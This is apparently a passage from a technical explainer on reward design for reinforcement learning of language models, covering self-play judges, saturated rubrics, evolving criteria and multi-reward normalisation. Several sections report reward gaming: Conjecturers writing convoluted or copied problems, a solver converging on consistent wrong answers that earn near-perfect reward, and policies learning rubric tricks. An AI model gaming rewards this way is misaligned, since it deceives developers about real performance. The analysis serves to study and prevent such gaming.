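Now suppose that every problem in a batch gets the same positive Guide score $g$. With $a_i$ for the solve reward of problem $i$, each product is $g a_i$, and

$$\hat r_i=\frac{g a_i-g\min_j a_j}{g\max_j a_j-g\min_j a_j}=\frac{a_i-\min_j a_j}{\max_j a_j-\min_j a_j}$$

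The $g$ cancels, so the update is the same whether the Guide gives every problem 2, gives every problem 8, or is absent. The scores need to be equal only among problems with a positive solve reward, because the product is zero for all the others. The Guide's logged spread over the whole batch can therefore overstate its influence.

Suppose instead that every solve reward is zero. Then every product is zero however high the Guide's scores are, and the rescaling formula becomes 0/0. The code has to put some number in its place, but no such number can bring back the differences between Guide scores that the multiplication removed. (In a sum of rewards, a high score on one component could make up for a zero on another.)

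Most batches fall between these extremes. The easiest 30 per cent of problems get a solve reward of zero, so, apart from a penalty for overlong outputs, the lowest product in a batch is zero and rescaling just divides by the highest. If two problems have equal solve rewards and Guide scores of 7 and 8, the first problem's rescaled reward is an eighth lower than the second's. If the batch contained no zeros, the same two scores could be rescaled to 0 and 1, much as GRPO stretches a narrow spread within a group. The zeros therefore keep small differences between Guide scores small, while a Guide score of zero makes the reward zero.

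### What the training curves leave open

During the main run, the share of targets that the Solver could prove in at least one of eight attempts rose steadily. Unlike the cumulative count of targets solved, this share can fall, so it can show whether the Solver is getting worse. The Conjecturer's mean solve reward also rose, while its mean Guide reward started high and stayed high. Bailey and colleagues attribute the high start to the prompt, which already asks for a simpler, related lemma. The curves suggest that the Conjecturer got better at finding problems of useful difficulty without its problems becoming less relevant or less tidy by the Guide's standard.

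The paper reports averages of the Guide's scores in the main text and appendices, but no standard deviation or histogram. The averages do not show how much the Guide affected any one update. A mean of 6 could come from a score of 6 on every problem, in which case the Guide cancels out, or from 8 on three quarters of the problems and 0 on the rest, in which case the Guide removes all reward from a quarter of them.

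The averages do contain one further clue, because

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{solve}}R_{\text{guide}}]=\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{solve}}]\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{guide}}]+\operatorname{Cov}(R_{\text{solve}},R_{\text{guide}})$$

Suppose that, in the batch of eights and zeros, the problems scored 0 have a solve reward of 0.8 and the others 0.4. The mean solve reward is 0.5 and the mean Guide score is 6, which multiply to 3, but the mean of the products is only 2.4. The shortfall of 0.6 means that problems with higher solve rewards tend to get lower Guide scores. Anyone who logs the two components and the total can calculate this shortfall, and its growth would be an early sign that the solve reward is leading the Conjecturer to produce low-quality problems. A shortfall of zero is less informative, because it can occur when the Guide score is constant or when it varies without any relation to the solve reward.

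Logging the standard deviation would help only partly, because the Conjecturer writes one problem per target and the log would show only the spread across the batch. Measuring the spread within a prompt would require several practice problems for the same target. A group with a machine with eight H200 GPUs could take the measurement, since the data set is public and the code page for *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* has separate scripts for the main run and each ablation (a run with one part removed or changed).

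### Removing the Guide

In one ablation, Bailey and colleagues trained the Conjecturer on the solve reward alone. It produced more practice problems that the Solver could learn from, which would look like success on most dashboards. But after about 4 million generations the problems became long and convoluted. Over 80 per cent had conclusions made of parts joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the target theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times as long as in the targets. With the Guide, both figures stayed close to those of the targets. One likely reason for the "or"s is that a statement like "A or B or C" is provable as long as one part is, while each extra part gives the Solver more ways to go wrong.

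The effect is large but partly built in. The Guide's rubric gives an automatic zero to conclusions with several unrelated alternatives, and the researchers designed that rubric to penalize flaws they had seen in a long test run. The drop in tangled conclusions is therefore weak evidence that the Guide would suppress a fault nobody had thought of. The number of targets proved is a more independent measure, because Lean checks the proofs without the Guide.

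On that measure the run with the Guide was ahead at every point, though not by much. To estimate where each run would end up, Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve

$$R_C=R_0+(A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_C$ is the share of targets solved after $C$ generations, $R_0$ is the initial share, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint, $B$ sets how quickly the curve levels off, and $A$ is the level it approaches. The fitted $A$ was 67.1 per cent with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. The difference amounts to about 53 theorems.

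When they refitted the main run to random halves of its data, $A$ had a standard deviation of 1.1 per cent, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The gap of 1.6 points is larger, but it is a difference between two fitted values. If the fit without the Guide is equally uncertain and the two errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of $1.1\times\sqrt2\approx1.6$, as large as the gap. Leaving out the last 30 per cent of the data also lowered the main run's asymptote by 1.6 per cent. Neither check covers the variation between two runs that differ only in their random seed. The run with the Guide led throughout training, which is some further evidence, although a cumulative curve that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. The Guide probably helps the Solver in the long run, but this is much less certain than its effect on the form of the problems.

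The full system's asymptote was 7 per cent above that of a Solver trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone, and most of that gain remained without the Guide. Showing the Conjecturer an unsolved target mattered more than the Guide did. When the researchers removed both, the Conjecturer wrote many problems that were hard for the Solver, but these did not help it solve the targets.

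### Freezing the Conjecturer

A simpler way to keep a Conjecturer from drifting is not to train it. When AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, practises for a particular problem, a frozen Gemini model writes the variants. In the SGS set-up, a frozen Conjecturer beat ordinary reinforcement learning but did worse than a trained one, with or without the Guide. The Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen Conjecturer tended to write, so the supply of useful practice shrank each round and the method turned back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

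A frozen Conjecturer would presumably also have a high and flat Guide score, since the trained one scored high before its first update. The flat curve alone is therefore consistent with both a Conjecturer that is improving within the Guide's limits and one that is not changing. In the main run, the rising solve reward shows that the Conjecturer is changing.

### How a flat score can act as a constraint

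Removing the Guide changed the problems a lot, even though the Guide's average score hardly moved and a constant score cancels out. This is because the Guide can give nearly equal scores to everything the Conjecturer writes now and very different scores to what the Conjecturer would start writing without the Guide.

Suppose that 99.9 per cent of practice problems are clean, with a solve reward of 0.4 and a Guide score of 7, and the remaining 0.1 per cent are tangled, with a solve reward of 0.8 and a Guide score of 0. The mean Guide score is 6.99, and with 1,500 unsolved targets, only one or two problems per round are tangled. Multiplying the solve reward by the Guide score gives 2.8 for a clean problem and 0 for a tangled one, or 1 and 0 after rescaling. Tangled problems therefore become rarer still, but the mean Guide score rises only from 6.99 towards 7, which looks flat on a chart. Without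 the Guide, the rescaled rewards are 0.5 for a clean problem and 1 for a tangled one. Tangled problems then receive about twice the average reward, and over enough rounds they become the majority.

So a component's score can stay high and flat either because the component is working as a constraint or because it is useless. If the Conjecturer had never tended to write tangled problems, the Guide's score would have been just as flat, and removing the Guide would have changed nothing. Only a run without the component can tell these cases apart, and it may have to be a long one. Without the Guide, the drift became marked only after about 4 million generations, so a developer who dropped the Guide for a few rounds as a test would probably have concluded that it was safe to leave out.

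*CompassPlay* (2026) provides a second example, using an adapted version of SGS and the same 3,323 theorems. Its Conjecturer starts from a seed, a theorem the Solver has already proved. The reward is the cosine between two gradients, one giving the direction in which training on the practice problem would move the Solver's parameters and the other giving the direction for training on the seed's proof. The easiest way to score well is to copy the seed. By round 39, 77.5 per cent of the eligible practice problems were identical to their seeds once the names were standardised, and by round 75, 96 per cent were near copies. The remedy was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor, $1-J$, where $J$ measures the token overlap between the two statements. With this change, copies made up less than 0.5 per cent from round 60 to round 150.

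Novelty did not work well as the only reward. Compared with rewarding the Conjecturer only for difficulty, rewarding it only for novelty led to 7.9 fewer solved targets on average, rewarding it only for alignment with the seed led to 3.1 more, and rewarding it for the product led to 13.6 more. These differences could be due to chance, since they are small for runs that solved about 2,000 targets and each method was run only once. The fall in copying is far too large to be due to chance. A factor that works poorly as the only reward can still be worth keeping because it blocks a shortcut such as copying.

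### When the Solver stops varying

Bailey and colleagues came close to the case in which every solve reward is zero when they trained the Solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO that uses the same group-relative advantages. The Solver's entropy collapsed quickly, and its solve rates clustered at 0 and 1. The Conjecturer received almost no reward and did not learn, and the final share of solved targets was essentially the same as with CISPO and no practice problems.

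The solve reward links the two models. If the Solver proves a theorem with probability $p$ on each attempt, eight attempts give a mixed result 99 per cent of the time at $p=0.5$ but only 8 per cent of the time at $p=0.99$ or $p=0.01$. A Solver that writes nearly the same proof every time has a $p$ close to 0 or 1 for each theorem. The solve reward is zero if all eight attempts fail, by the rule for impossible problems, and also if all eight succeed, because $1-s$ is then zero. The Guide score multiplies the solve reward, so a high score cannot help in either case.

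The trouble is in the Solver, but a developer who saw only the Conjecturer's falling reward might well suspect the Conjecturer or its judge. The Solver's entropy and the share of practice problems with mixed results would both help the developer find the source. How well entropy works as a warning in general is a separate question, but here low entropy in the Solver's policy removes the Conjecturer's reward through a definite mechanism.

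The experiment doesn't isolate entropy as the cause. Under CISPO the Solver also learns from failed attempts and from problems it usually solves, and the researchers used a learning rate a third as high. They suggest that CISPO might work with an entropy bonus or a penalty for drifting from the base model, and a run with either would test their explanation more directly. Entropy and the practice problems may also affect each other. With REINFORCE$^{1/2}$, the Solver's entropy declined slowly when it trained on the targets alone but remained stable when it also had practice problems, so a steady supply of problems at the right level may help keep its entropy from falling.

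Where one network plays both roles, entropy should be logged separately for each role. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, did this for the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which a single model writes coding problems and solves them. Entropy was consistently lower in the solving role than in the writing role, so a combined figure makes the solver look more varied than it is. Leaving out the updates for the writing role kept overall entropy higher. Changing the reward for writing so that it peaked at a solve rate of 50 per cent had little effect on entropy and lowered final validation accuracy by 2 per cent.

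### Why a frozen Guide may not be enough

Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide will probably not be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a good stepping stone will change as the Solver improves. The Guide would then have to learn too, and they propose training it on the Solver's later progress. For example, a practice problem could count as good if the Solver proves the target problem soon afterwards.

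Their data give this idea some support. For the last 300 targets that the Solver proved, the practice problems were suitable for training more and more often as the proof approached. We would expect this if the problems helped, but also if the Solver was simply getting better at that kind of mathematics. In that case, the label would give credit to problems that contributed nothing.

A Guide that learns would also be harder to monitor. When the Guide's weights and prompt are fixed, any change in its average score beyond sampling noise must come from the problems. With a learning Guide, the average could also rise because the Guide has become more lenient. The rescoring test would show whether that had happened, if the stored set included some tangled problems.

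### Filtering problems before rewarding them

The Guide affects only the Conjecturer's reward. If it gives a problem zero but the Solver proves that problem in two of eight attempts, the Solver still trains on the proofs. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a control at a different point, a filter that decides which problems enter the training data. They argue that this filter matters more than the design of the reward, where most work on unstable self-play has concentrated.

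In their main task, a 4-billion-parameter model plays two roles. The writer produces a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicts the output. The filter runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs finish with the same output. The solver's reward is either correctness, checked against the real output, or agreement, the share of its sixteen attempts that gave the same answer. The writer earns more for problems that the solver gets wrong, judged against either the real output or the output the writer claimed. The researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, where each valid program returns a single integer, the same one on every run.

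| Writer's reference | Solver's reward | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Artificial language, filter on | Artificial language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Correctness | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Claimed output | Correctness | – | 0.006 | – | 0.58 |

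The figures are accuracies on held-out problems. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

With the filter off and agreement as the reward, the solver converged on giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. Once all sixteen attempts agree, each earns 1 and the reward no longer changes the policy. Within about 200 steps in Python, the reward exceeded the true accuracy by roughly 1.0, so the reward was almost perfect while almost no answers were correct. A log of the reward's mean and spread would look the same for a solver that had mastered its task. The collapse came sooner when the writer had access to the real outputs. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the cleaner problems such a writer produces, which make it easier for the solver to reach a consensus.

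A reward for correctness failed in Python for a different reason. Without the filter, the writer produced programs whose output depended on things like random hashing or side effects, so the "correct" answer was not stable and the reward carried little information. This could not happen in the artificial language, where a solver rewarded for correctness ended at 0.50 or 0.58 without the filter. With 150 test problems, neither figure is clearly different from the starting 0.53. In Python the filter decided the outcome, but in the artificial language without the filter, whether the model held its level or got worse depended on the reward. These results support a weaker claim than Pu and colleagues' conclusion that the filter determines stability and the reward does not.

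SGS resembles the artificial language in this respect, because Lean already performs much of the filter's function. Lean accepts no proof of a false statement, so the Solver cannot learn from one, and a proof's validity does not change between runs. Lean cannot reject true statements that are pointless and convoluted, and problems of this kind multiplied without the Guide. Even so, the Solver went on learning without the Guide and ended slightly lower, whereas the Python models without a filter fell far below where they had started. Pu and colleagues regard their filter and the Guide as independent measures that a developer could combine.

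They also tested a leaky filter with the agreement reward, letting through a set fraction of the programs that should have failed. At a 5 per cent leak, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training problems jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy then fell from 0.651 at a 20 per cent leak to 0.004 at 40 per cent. A broader average that included other tasks was still 0.329 at a 40 per cent leak, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. A developer who followed only the broad average would have missed the collapse, although the training gap had already widened at a 5 per cent leak. In another run, they trained with a strict filter for 150 steps and then introduced a 5 per cent leak. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400 but had dropped to 0.420 by step 450, compared with 0.674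 in the strict run. Oddly, the late leak did more harm than the same leak from the beginning, but this may be only variation between single runs.

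## Judges and rubrics that give almost everything full marks

Bailey and colleagues published only averages of the Guide's scores. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, logged the individual scores of a judge with a similar role, and 95.5 per cent of them were the maximum.

### A judge that gave the top score 573 times in 600

Their system, TraceLift, divides the work between two models. A planner reads a problem and writes a reasoning trace, which is a plan or derivation without the final answer. A frozen executor reads the problem and the trace and writes the code or answer, and a program checks the result. Training changes only the planner, whose reward is

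$$R = 0.5\,e + 0.5\,s\,u,\qquad u=\hat p-\hat p_0$$

Here $e$ is 1 if the executor's result passes the check and 0 if it fails, and $s$ is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the trace. The uplift $u$ is the executor's success rate over three attempts with the trace, $\hat p$, minus its success rate without it, $\hat p_0$. The product is meant to reward traces that are both well reasoned and useful.

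In the main version, $s$ comes from a reward model that the researchers trained for this purpose. In one ablation, it came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model prompted with the same rubric. This judge gave the top score to 573 of 600 logged traces. Its mean score over all 600 was 0.990, so the other 27 must have averaged about 0.78.

Suppose the judge gives every trace the same score $c$. The reward becomes

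$$R = 0.5\,e + 0.5\,c\,(\hat p-\hat p_0)$$

so the judge only sets the weight of the uplift. The term $\hat p_0$ depends on the problem and not on the trace, so it cancels when GRPO compares traces for one problem. That leaves $e$ and $\hat p$, which both measure how often the executor succeeds with the trace, one from a single attempt and the other from three. The planner is then learning from execution alone, measured with a few extra attempts.

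| Reward for the planner | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Average of four code benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained planner) | 68.90 | 60.37 | 50.49 |
| Execution only | 70.12 | 61.59 | 52.28 |
| Execution, and uplift × prompted judge | 67.07 | 62.20 | 51.54 |
| Execution, and uplift × trained reward model | 72.56 | 64.02 | 54.89 |
| Execution, and trained reward model without uplift | 65.85 | 60.37 | 51.55 |

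HumanEval has 164 short programming problems, and HumanEval+ tests solutions to the same problems more strictly. On HumanEval, the planner that learned from the trained reward model solved the equivalent of nine more problems than the planner that learned from the judge. On HumanEval+, it solved the equivalent of three more. The judge's planner solved three fewer problems than the untrained planner on HumanEval but three more on HumanEval+, so these two benchmarks don't show whether training with the judge helped.

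Han and colleagues attribute the weak result to saturation. Saturation explains why the judge added nothing, but not why the planner trained with it finished 0.7 points below execution-only training on average, since a constant judge should do about as well as execution alone. They report no run with $s$ fixed at 1, which would have tested this. The gap may be chance, or the 27 lower scores may have done some harm. If eight traces have the same execution results and an uplift of 1/3, and the judge gives seven of them 1.0 and one 0.78, the rewards differ by less than 0.04, but GRPO turns them into advantages of 0.38 for the seven and −2.65 for the eighth. A nearly saturated judge therefore has the most influence in groups where execution results tie, and one careless grade can determine the whole update for such a group.

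The trained reward model seems to distinguish sound traces from flawed ones much better than the judge does. On held-out groups it gave sound reference traces 0.933 on average and flawed ones 0.273, and it ranked the reference first in 96.3 per cent of 299 groups. However, Han and colleagues had inserted the flaws into solutions of school mathematics problems, using the same procedure that produced the reward model's training data. The comparison with the judge used code, and the validation did not cover the planner's own traces. Having the judge grade the same 299 groups would have helped to show whether the judge or the planner caused the saturation.

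A quality score that distinguished between traces was also not enough by itself. With the trained reward model but no uplift factor, the planner did no better than with the saturated judge, probably because a trace can read well without helping the executor.

If each of eight traces independently had a 95.5 per cent chance of the top score, all eight would get it with probability $0.955^8\approx0.69$, so the judge would not distinguish between the traces in about 69 per cent of groups. Real scores are not independent, because traces for the same problem tend to resemble each other. Suppose the 600 traces formed 75 groups of eight. If the 27 lower scores fell in 27 different groups, 64 per cent of groups would contain only top scores. If they fell in only four groups, about 95 per cent would.

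### How one criterion stops teaching

Rubric criteria can saturate one at a time. Early in training, perhaps half of a policy's reports cite their sources. A few hundred steps later they all do, so the criterion "cites sources" adds the same point to every score and no longer affects the advantages.

A group's total scores can still vary when every output meets most of the rubric's criteria. Suppose a rubric has five criteria worth 0.2 each, all eight outputs meet four of them, and four outputs meet the fifth. The scores are 1.0 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so GRPO's advantages are 1 and −1. A log of zero-spread groups would miss this group, even though one criterion now determines the entire update. If that criterion is the vaguest of the five, the update is mostly noise. Only a log of each criterion's spread would show that the other four no longer vary.

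*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recorded when each criterion in its initial rubrics first gave full credit to all eight outputs for a prompt. The cumulative share of these criteria grew throughout training, and faster towards the end. A cumulative share can never fall, but it would not have accelerated if the chance of a criterion giving all eight outputs full credit had stayed constant. It probably accelerated because the policy was learning to meet the criteria.

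Most ties occur at the top of the scale. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, examined 32,653 groups and found that 24.5 per cent had no spread in their scores. In 95.5 per cent of those groups, every score was at least 0.8, and in 2.2 per cent, every score was 0.2 or less. A criterion that no output meets also contributes nothing to the advantages, but Tian and colleagues keep such a criterion because it may describe something the policy has yet to learn.

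### Writing new criteria as the policy changes

One remedy is to keep adding criteria during training. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long, cited reports. Before training, a language model reads search results for each question and writes an initial set of criteria that apply for the whole run. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the sampled reports, their search histories and the existing criteria, and proposes more. Some of the new criteria describe strengths or newly found facts that the rubric misses, and others describe faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look precise.

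A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then scores each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The training code deletes any added criterion on which all reports score the same, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps the top ones, up to a fixed number.

Without the added criteria, the average benchmark score was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. The quality of the initial rubric also mattered. In 500-step runs without added criteria, one general rubric for all questions left the average almost unchanged, at 54.8 compared with 54.7 before training, while question-specific rubrics based on search results raised it to 56.7. The method does not depend on a scorer much stronger than the policy. When Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model from which they had started training the policy, the score after 1,000 steps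 was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning.

Changing the criteria makes the mean reward harder to interpret, because a score of 0.7 at step 200 and the same score at step 2,000 come from different rubrics. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward did not always do best on benchmarks, although reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a run.

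Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, used correct answers to decide which criteria to trust. In their method, RLCER, one model both solves mathematics problems and writes criteria for good reasoning. A frozen verifier marks which of the sampled solutions meet each criterion. Criterion $k$ counts towards the reward only if

$$\operatorname{std}(v_k)>0\quad\text{and}\quad\operatorname{corr}(v_k,z)>0.2$$

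where $v_k$ lists the verifier's marks (1 or 0) and $z$ lists which solutions reached the right answer. The solver gets a bonus for meeting the valid criteria, on top of its reward for a correct answer. When the model writes criteria, its main reward is the share of them that turn out to be valid.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, RLCER beat training on correct answers alone on six of seven benchmarks and did worse on the seventh, a set of medical questions. Many of the gains were small. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, accuracy rose from 34.8 to 37.5 per cent, a gain of less than one problem. Stronger evidence that the criteria carried information is that the solver improved when its only reward came from them, but not when random numbers replaced their scores.

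In an ablation, Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for writing valid criteria. The correlation between the criteria and correct answers stayed flat, while the solver's average reward from the criteria rose as it learned to satisfy them. With the validity reward in place, the correlation rose and the solver's average reward fell, because the criteria became harder to meet. This run reached higher accuracy, so a developer who chose between the two by the solver's reward alone would have chosen the worse one.

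RLCER needs problems with known answers, so it does not work for essays or medical advice. It also fails when every solution in a group is correct, because the correlation is then undefined.

### Replacing only the saturated criteria

Tian and colleagues object that ranking criteria by spread can discard a criterion that still separates outputs, because others separate them more. In their method, RARE, a criterion can be replaced only when all eight outputs receive full credit on it. GPT-5.4 compares the outputs and writes up to three replacements to capture differences that the other criteria miss. The judge scores the same outputs on the new criteria, and the policy trains on the revised totals immediately. All other criteria and scores stay the same.

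The test of RARE used scripts for short videos and a 4-billion-parameter policy. Of 3,336 replacement events, 80.0 per cent brought at least one script below full credit. Most of these also restored some variance in the scores (78.2 per cent of all events), but in the rest every script lost the same amount. Of the 846 replacements that separated outputs in the first pass through the data and returned unchanged in the second, 24.5 per cent gave full credit to all eight scripts in the second pass.

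Tian and colleagues compared replacements that describe a desired quality, replacements that describe a flaw seen in the outputs, and a mix of both. The final score, from 0 to 100, combines twelve fixed measures of script quality.

| Rubric | Replacements that restored variance | Saturated again later | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | – | – | 71.98 |
| Desired qualities | 67.5% | 34.1% | 73.96 |
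| Mixture | 76.4% | 36.3% | 74.63 |
| Observed flaws | 78.2% | 24.5% | 75.80 |

Criteria about flaws may work best because a flaw that appears in only some of the eight scripts separates those scripts from the rest. Tian and colleagues also adapted DR Tulu's method to script writing, where it scored 70.37, below even the fixed rubric. This is only weak evidence against ranking by spread, because DR Tulu's criteria draw on facts that the policy finds through search, and few such facts exist for an invented story.

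GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and graded the final scripts, so the policy might have learned GPT-5.4's preferences. But Claude Sonnet 5 and human raters also preferred scripts from the policy trained with flaw criteria to those from the policy trained with fixed rubrics. In 60 pairs of scripts, a majority of three human raters chose the RARE script 38 times and the fixed-rubric script 13 times.

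A separate experiment isolates the effect of one rubric revision, using a variant of RARE in which all prompts for the same type of video share a rubric. At the first revision for each of three video types, the researchers made two copies of the training run with the same policy, optimiser state and order of data. One copy continued for 20 steps with the old rubric and the other with the revised one. Averaged over the three types, the copy with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher after 5 steps and 0.79 higher after 20. This design rules out most other explanations, but the result rests on three pairs of short runs, and the variant gained only 1.08 points over a fixed shared rubric in full training.

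Removing a saturated criterion is risky because, as the Guide illustrates, its score can be flat because the criterion is preventing a fault. To test for this, Tian and colleagues sampled new scripts after each pass through the data and graded them on both the replaced criteria and their successors, across 940 replacements. The average score on the replaced criteria was 0.943 after the first pass and 0.957 at the end of training, so the policy still met them. However, these runs lasted only 94 to 132 steps, and the drift in self-play without the Guide took far longer to appear.

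The same data suggest that RARE often replaced criteria too early. It replaced a criterion when all eight scripts got full credit. But when eight new scripts were sampled after the first pass, at least one fell short on the old criteria in 44.0 per cent of events, compared with 53.4 per cent for the new criteria. Some of this may be because the policy had become slightly worse at things it no longer got credit for. But a rule based on one group of eight perfect scores will also replace many criteria because of lucky groups. In a test on stored scores, using only four of the eight scripts would have made a criterion look saturated in 13.2 per cent of cases when the full eight showed that it was not. Waiting for two or three perfect groups in a row would reduce such errors but would slow the response.

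Scores also cluster strongly by prompt. After the first pass, 86.6 per cent of individual scripts had full credit on the old criteria. If the scripts were independent, 32 per cent of groups would have been unanimous, but 56.0 per cent were. The 69 per cent calculated for TraceLift's judge is therefore probably too low as well.

### Training the rubric writer when scores tie

RARE gets new criteria from a stronger model, while RACE, by Chen and colleagues, trains the model that writes the rubrics. In RACE, a single 8-billion-parameter model writes both the answers and the rubrics, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge scores the answers against the rubrics.

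They began with an existing method that alternates between the two kinds of training on a fixed schedule. On 100 test prompts, the share of groups with no spread stayed between 27 and 32 per cent up to step 800, then jumped to 44 per cent at step 1,000, a change that a fixed schedule cannot respond to.

RACE uses the texts of answers as well as their scores to tell a failing rubric from a repetitive policy. It first selects groups whose scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.03 or tie in at least 70 per cent of pairs, and adjusts both thresholds during training. If the answers in such a group share most of their phrasing and meaning, RACE discards the group. If they differ, it treats the rubric as the cause, leaves the group out of the policy update, and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. This sorting is quick and needs no human grader, but it can wrongly blame the rubric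 when different answers deserve the same score. For example, it would count eight correct but differently worded solutions to an arithmetic problem as a rubric failure.

When about 40 per cent of recent groups have high scores and little spread, training switches to the rubric writer. Each new rubric earns

$$\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ is the gap between the two stored answers under the old rubric and $m$ is their gap under the new one. A rubric that reverses their order gets a negative reward. One that merely matches the old gap already gets the maximum if that gap was at least 0.05, so the formula restores a modest separation and does not push for an ever wider one. Training returns to the policy once this reward stops improving.

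RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule. About a third of that gain came from one reasoning benchmark, BBH. Switching at random times gave 71.4, training the policy on all groups gave 70.8, and training the rubric writer on randomly chosen prompts instead of the stored failures gave 71.4. Each of these changes removed all or nearly all of the gain. This may be because the parts depend on one another, but the full system may also have had a favourable run, and the reported averages don't include a measure of variation between runs.

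RACE kept the share of groups whose scores were all tied near its overall value of 24.5 per cent, while the average spread within groups shrank from 0.073 to 0.064.

In the paper, a conventional reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench 2, far above the 49.2 of RACE's rubrics, yet the policy trained on it averaged only 63.5 on the eight benchmarks. The reward model may have given different responses rewards that were too close together, the problem described by the theorem on reward variance, or the policy may have learned to exploit the reward model.

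### When a high spread is only noise

All these methods favour criteria on which outputs score differently, but selecting for spread does not distinguish real differences in quality from grading noise.

Ranking criteria by standard deviation can even place noisy ones above useful ones. A precise criterion that detects a serious error in one of eight outputs has a standard deviation of 0.33. A criterion so vague that the judge's verdict amounts to a coin toss would rank higher 93 per cent of the time, because its standard deviation is larger whenever two to six outputs pass. Grading at temperature 0 does not help, because it makes the verdicts almost repeatable but no less arbitrary. Rewording the outputs slightly and grading them again would expose the vague criterion, but would require more judge calls.

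DR Tulu limits the damage by keeping its initial criteria permanently, so noisy additions never make up the whole rubric. Exploitable criteria are a separate problem. If a criterion rewards a trick, the filter deletes it once every output uses the trick and the spread of scores falls to zero, but by then the policy has learned the trick. In DR Tulu, GPT-4.1 can catch the trick earlier because it reads the outputs and can write a criterion against a fault it finds. The filter deletes that criterion too once all outputs avoid the fault, so GPT-4.1 has to notice the fault again if it returns.

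RLCER's correlation test is stricter, but a criterion can still pass it by chance. If half of the solutions are correct, a criterion scored by coin toss passes the threshold of 0.2 about 36 per cent of the time with eight solutions and about 23 per cent with sixteen. This does limited harm to the solver, because a criterion that passes by luck has still given more credit to the correct solutions in that group, but it rewards the rubric writer for a useless criterion.

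In RACE, a new rubric must preserve the old order of the two stored answers, which makes it less likely to separate them by an unrelated difference. But RACE stores these pairs because the old rubric barely separated the group, so the order may be noise. When all scores tie exactly, a fixed rule decides which answer counts as better. Chen and colleagues found gaps below 0.025 in 5.23 per cent of the cases they examined, so the most severe form of this problem was uncommon.

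*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also rewards a model for writing criteria that separate outputs, and for writing sets of criteria whose scores agree with those of other sets. A frozen copy of the initial policy rejects criteria that are false, unsupported or redundant. To measure how many bad criteria remained at the end of training, annotators with experience of medical rubrics checked those for 20 medical prompts. With the frozen copy, 8 of 157 criteria were invalid. Without it, 75 of 192 were, including 30 that conflicted with medical facts. The rewards for separation and agreement hadn't filtered out these 75, probably because criteria written by one model can share its mistakes.

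Removing either check lowered the trained policy's scores. Without the reward for separating outputs, its score on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, fell from 45.1 to 38.9. Without the verifier, its HealthBench score fell only to 43.1, but its score on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, fell from 53.8 to 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3. A developer who tracked only HealthBench would have seen a clear improvement over the untrained model's 34.2 and had little reason to suspect that more than a third of the added criteria were invalid.

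## Several rewards in one sum: what the total hides

The criteria in a rubric usually come from one judge and share one scale. Many training runs instead combine rewards that measure different things, such as whether an answer is correct, has the right format and is short enough. The usual method is to add these rewards and apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in the NVIDIA paper *GDPO* how much information this can lose.

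### Different rewards, identical advantages

When GRPO sums two rewards that are each 0 or 1 and samples two outputs per prompt, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071. Totals of 0 and 2, or of 1 and 2, give the same advantages. (These figures use $G-1$ in the standard deviation. With $G$ they would be −1 and 1.) So when one output earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both.

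The sum hides even more when totals tie. Suppose three outputs score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so every advantage is zero. Logging only the total would show no spread within the group, although both rewards vary.

Liu and colleagues' method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each component before adding. For component $k$, prompt $i$ and output $j$,

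$$A_k^{(i,j)}=\frac{r_k^{(i,j)}-\operatorname{mean}_j r_k^{(i,j)}}{\operatorname{std}_j r_k^{(i,j)}},\qquad A^{(i,j)}=\sum_k w_k A_k^{(i,j)},\qquad \hat A^{(i,j)}=\frac{A^{(i,j)}-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}A}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}A+\epsilon}$$

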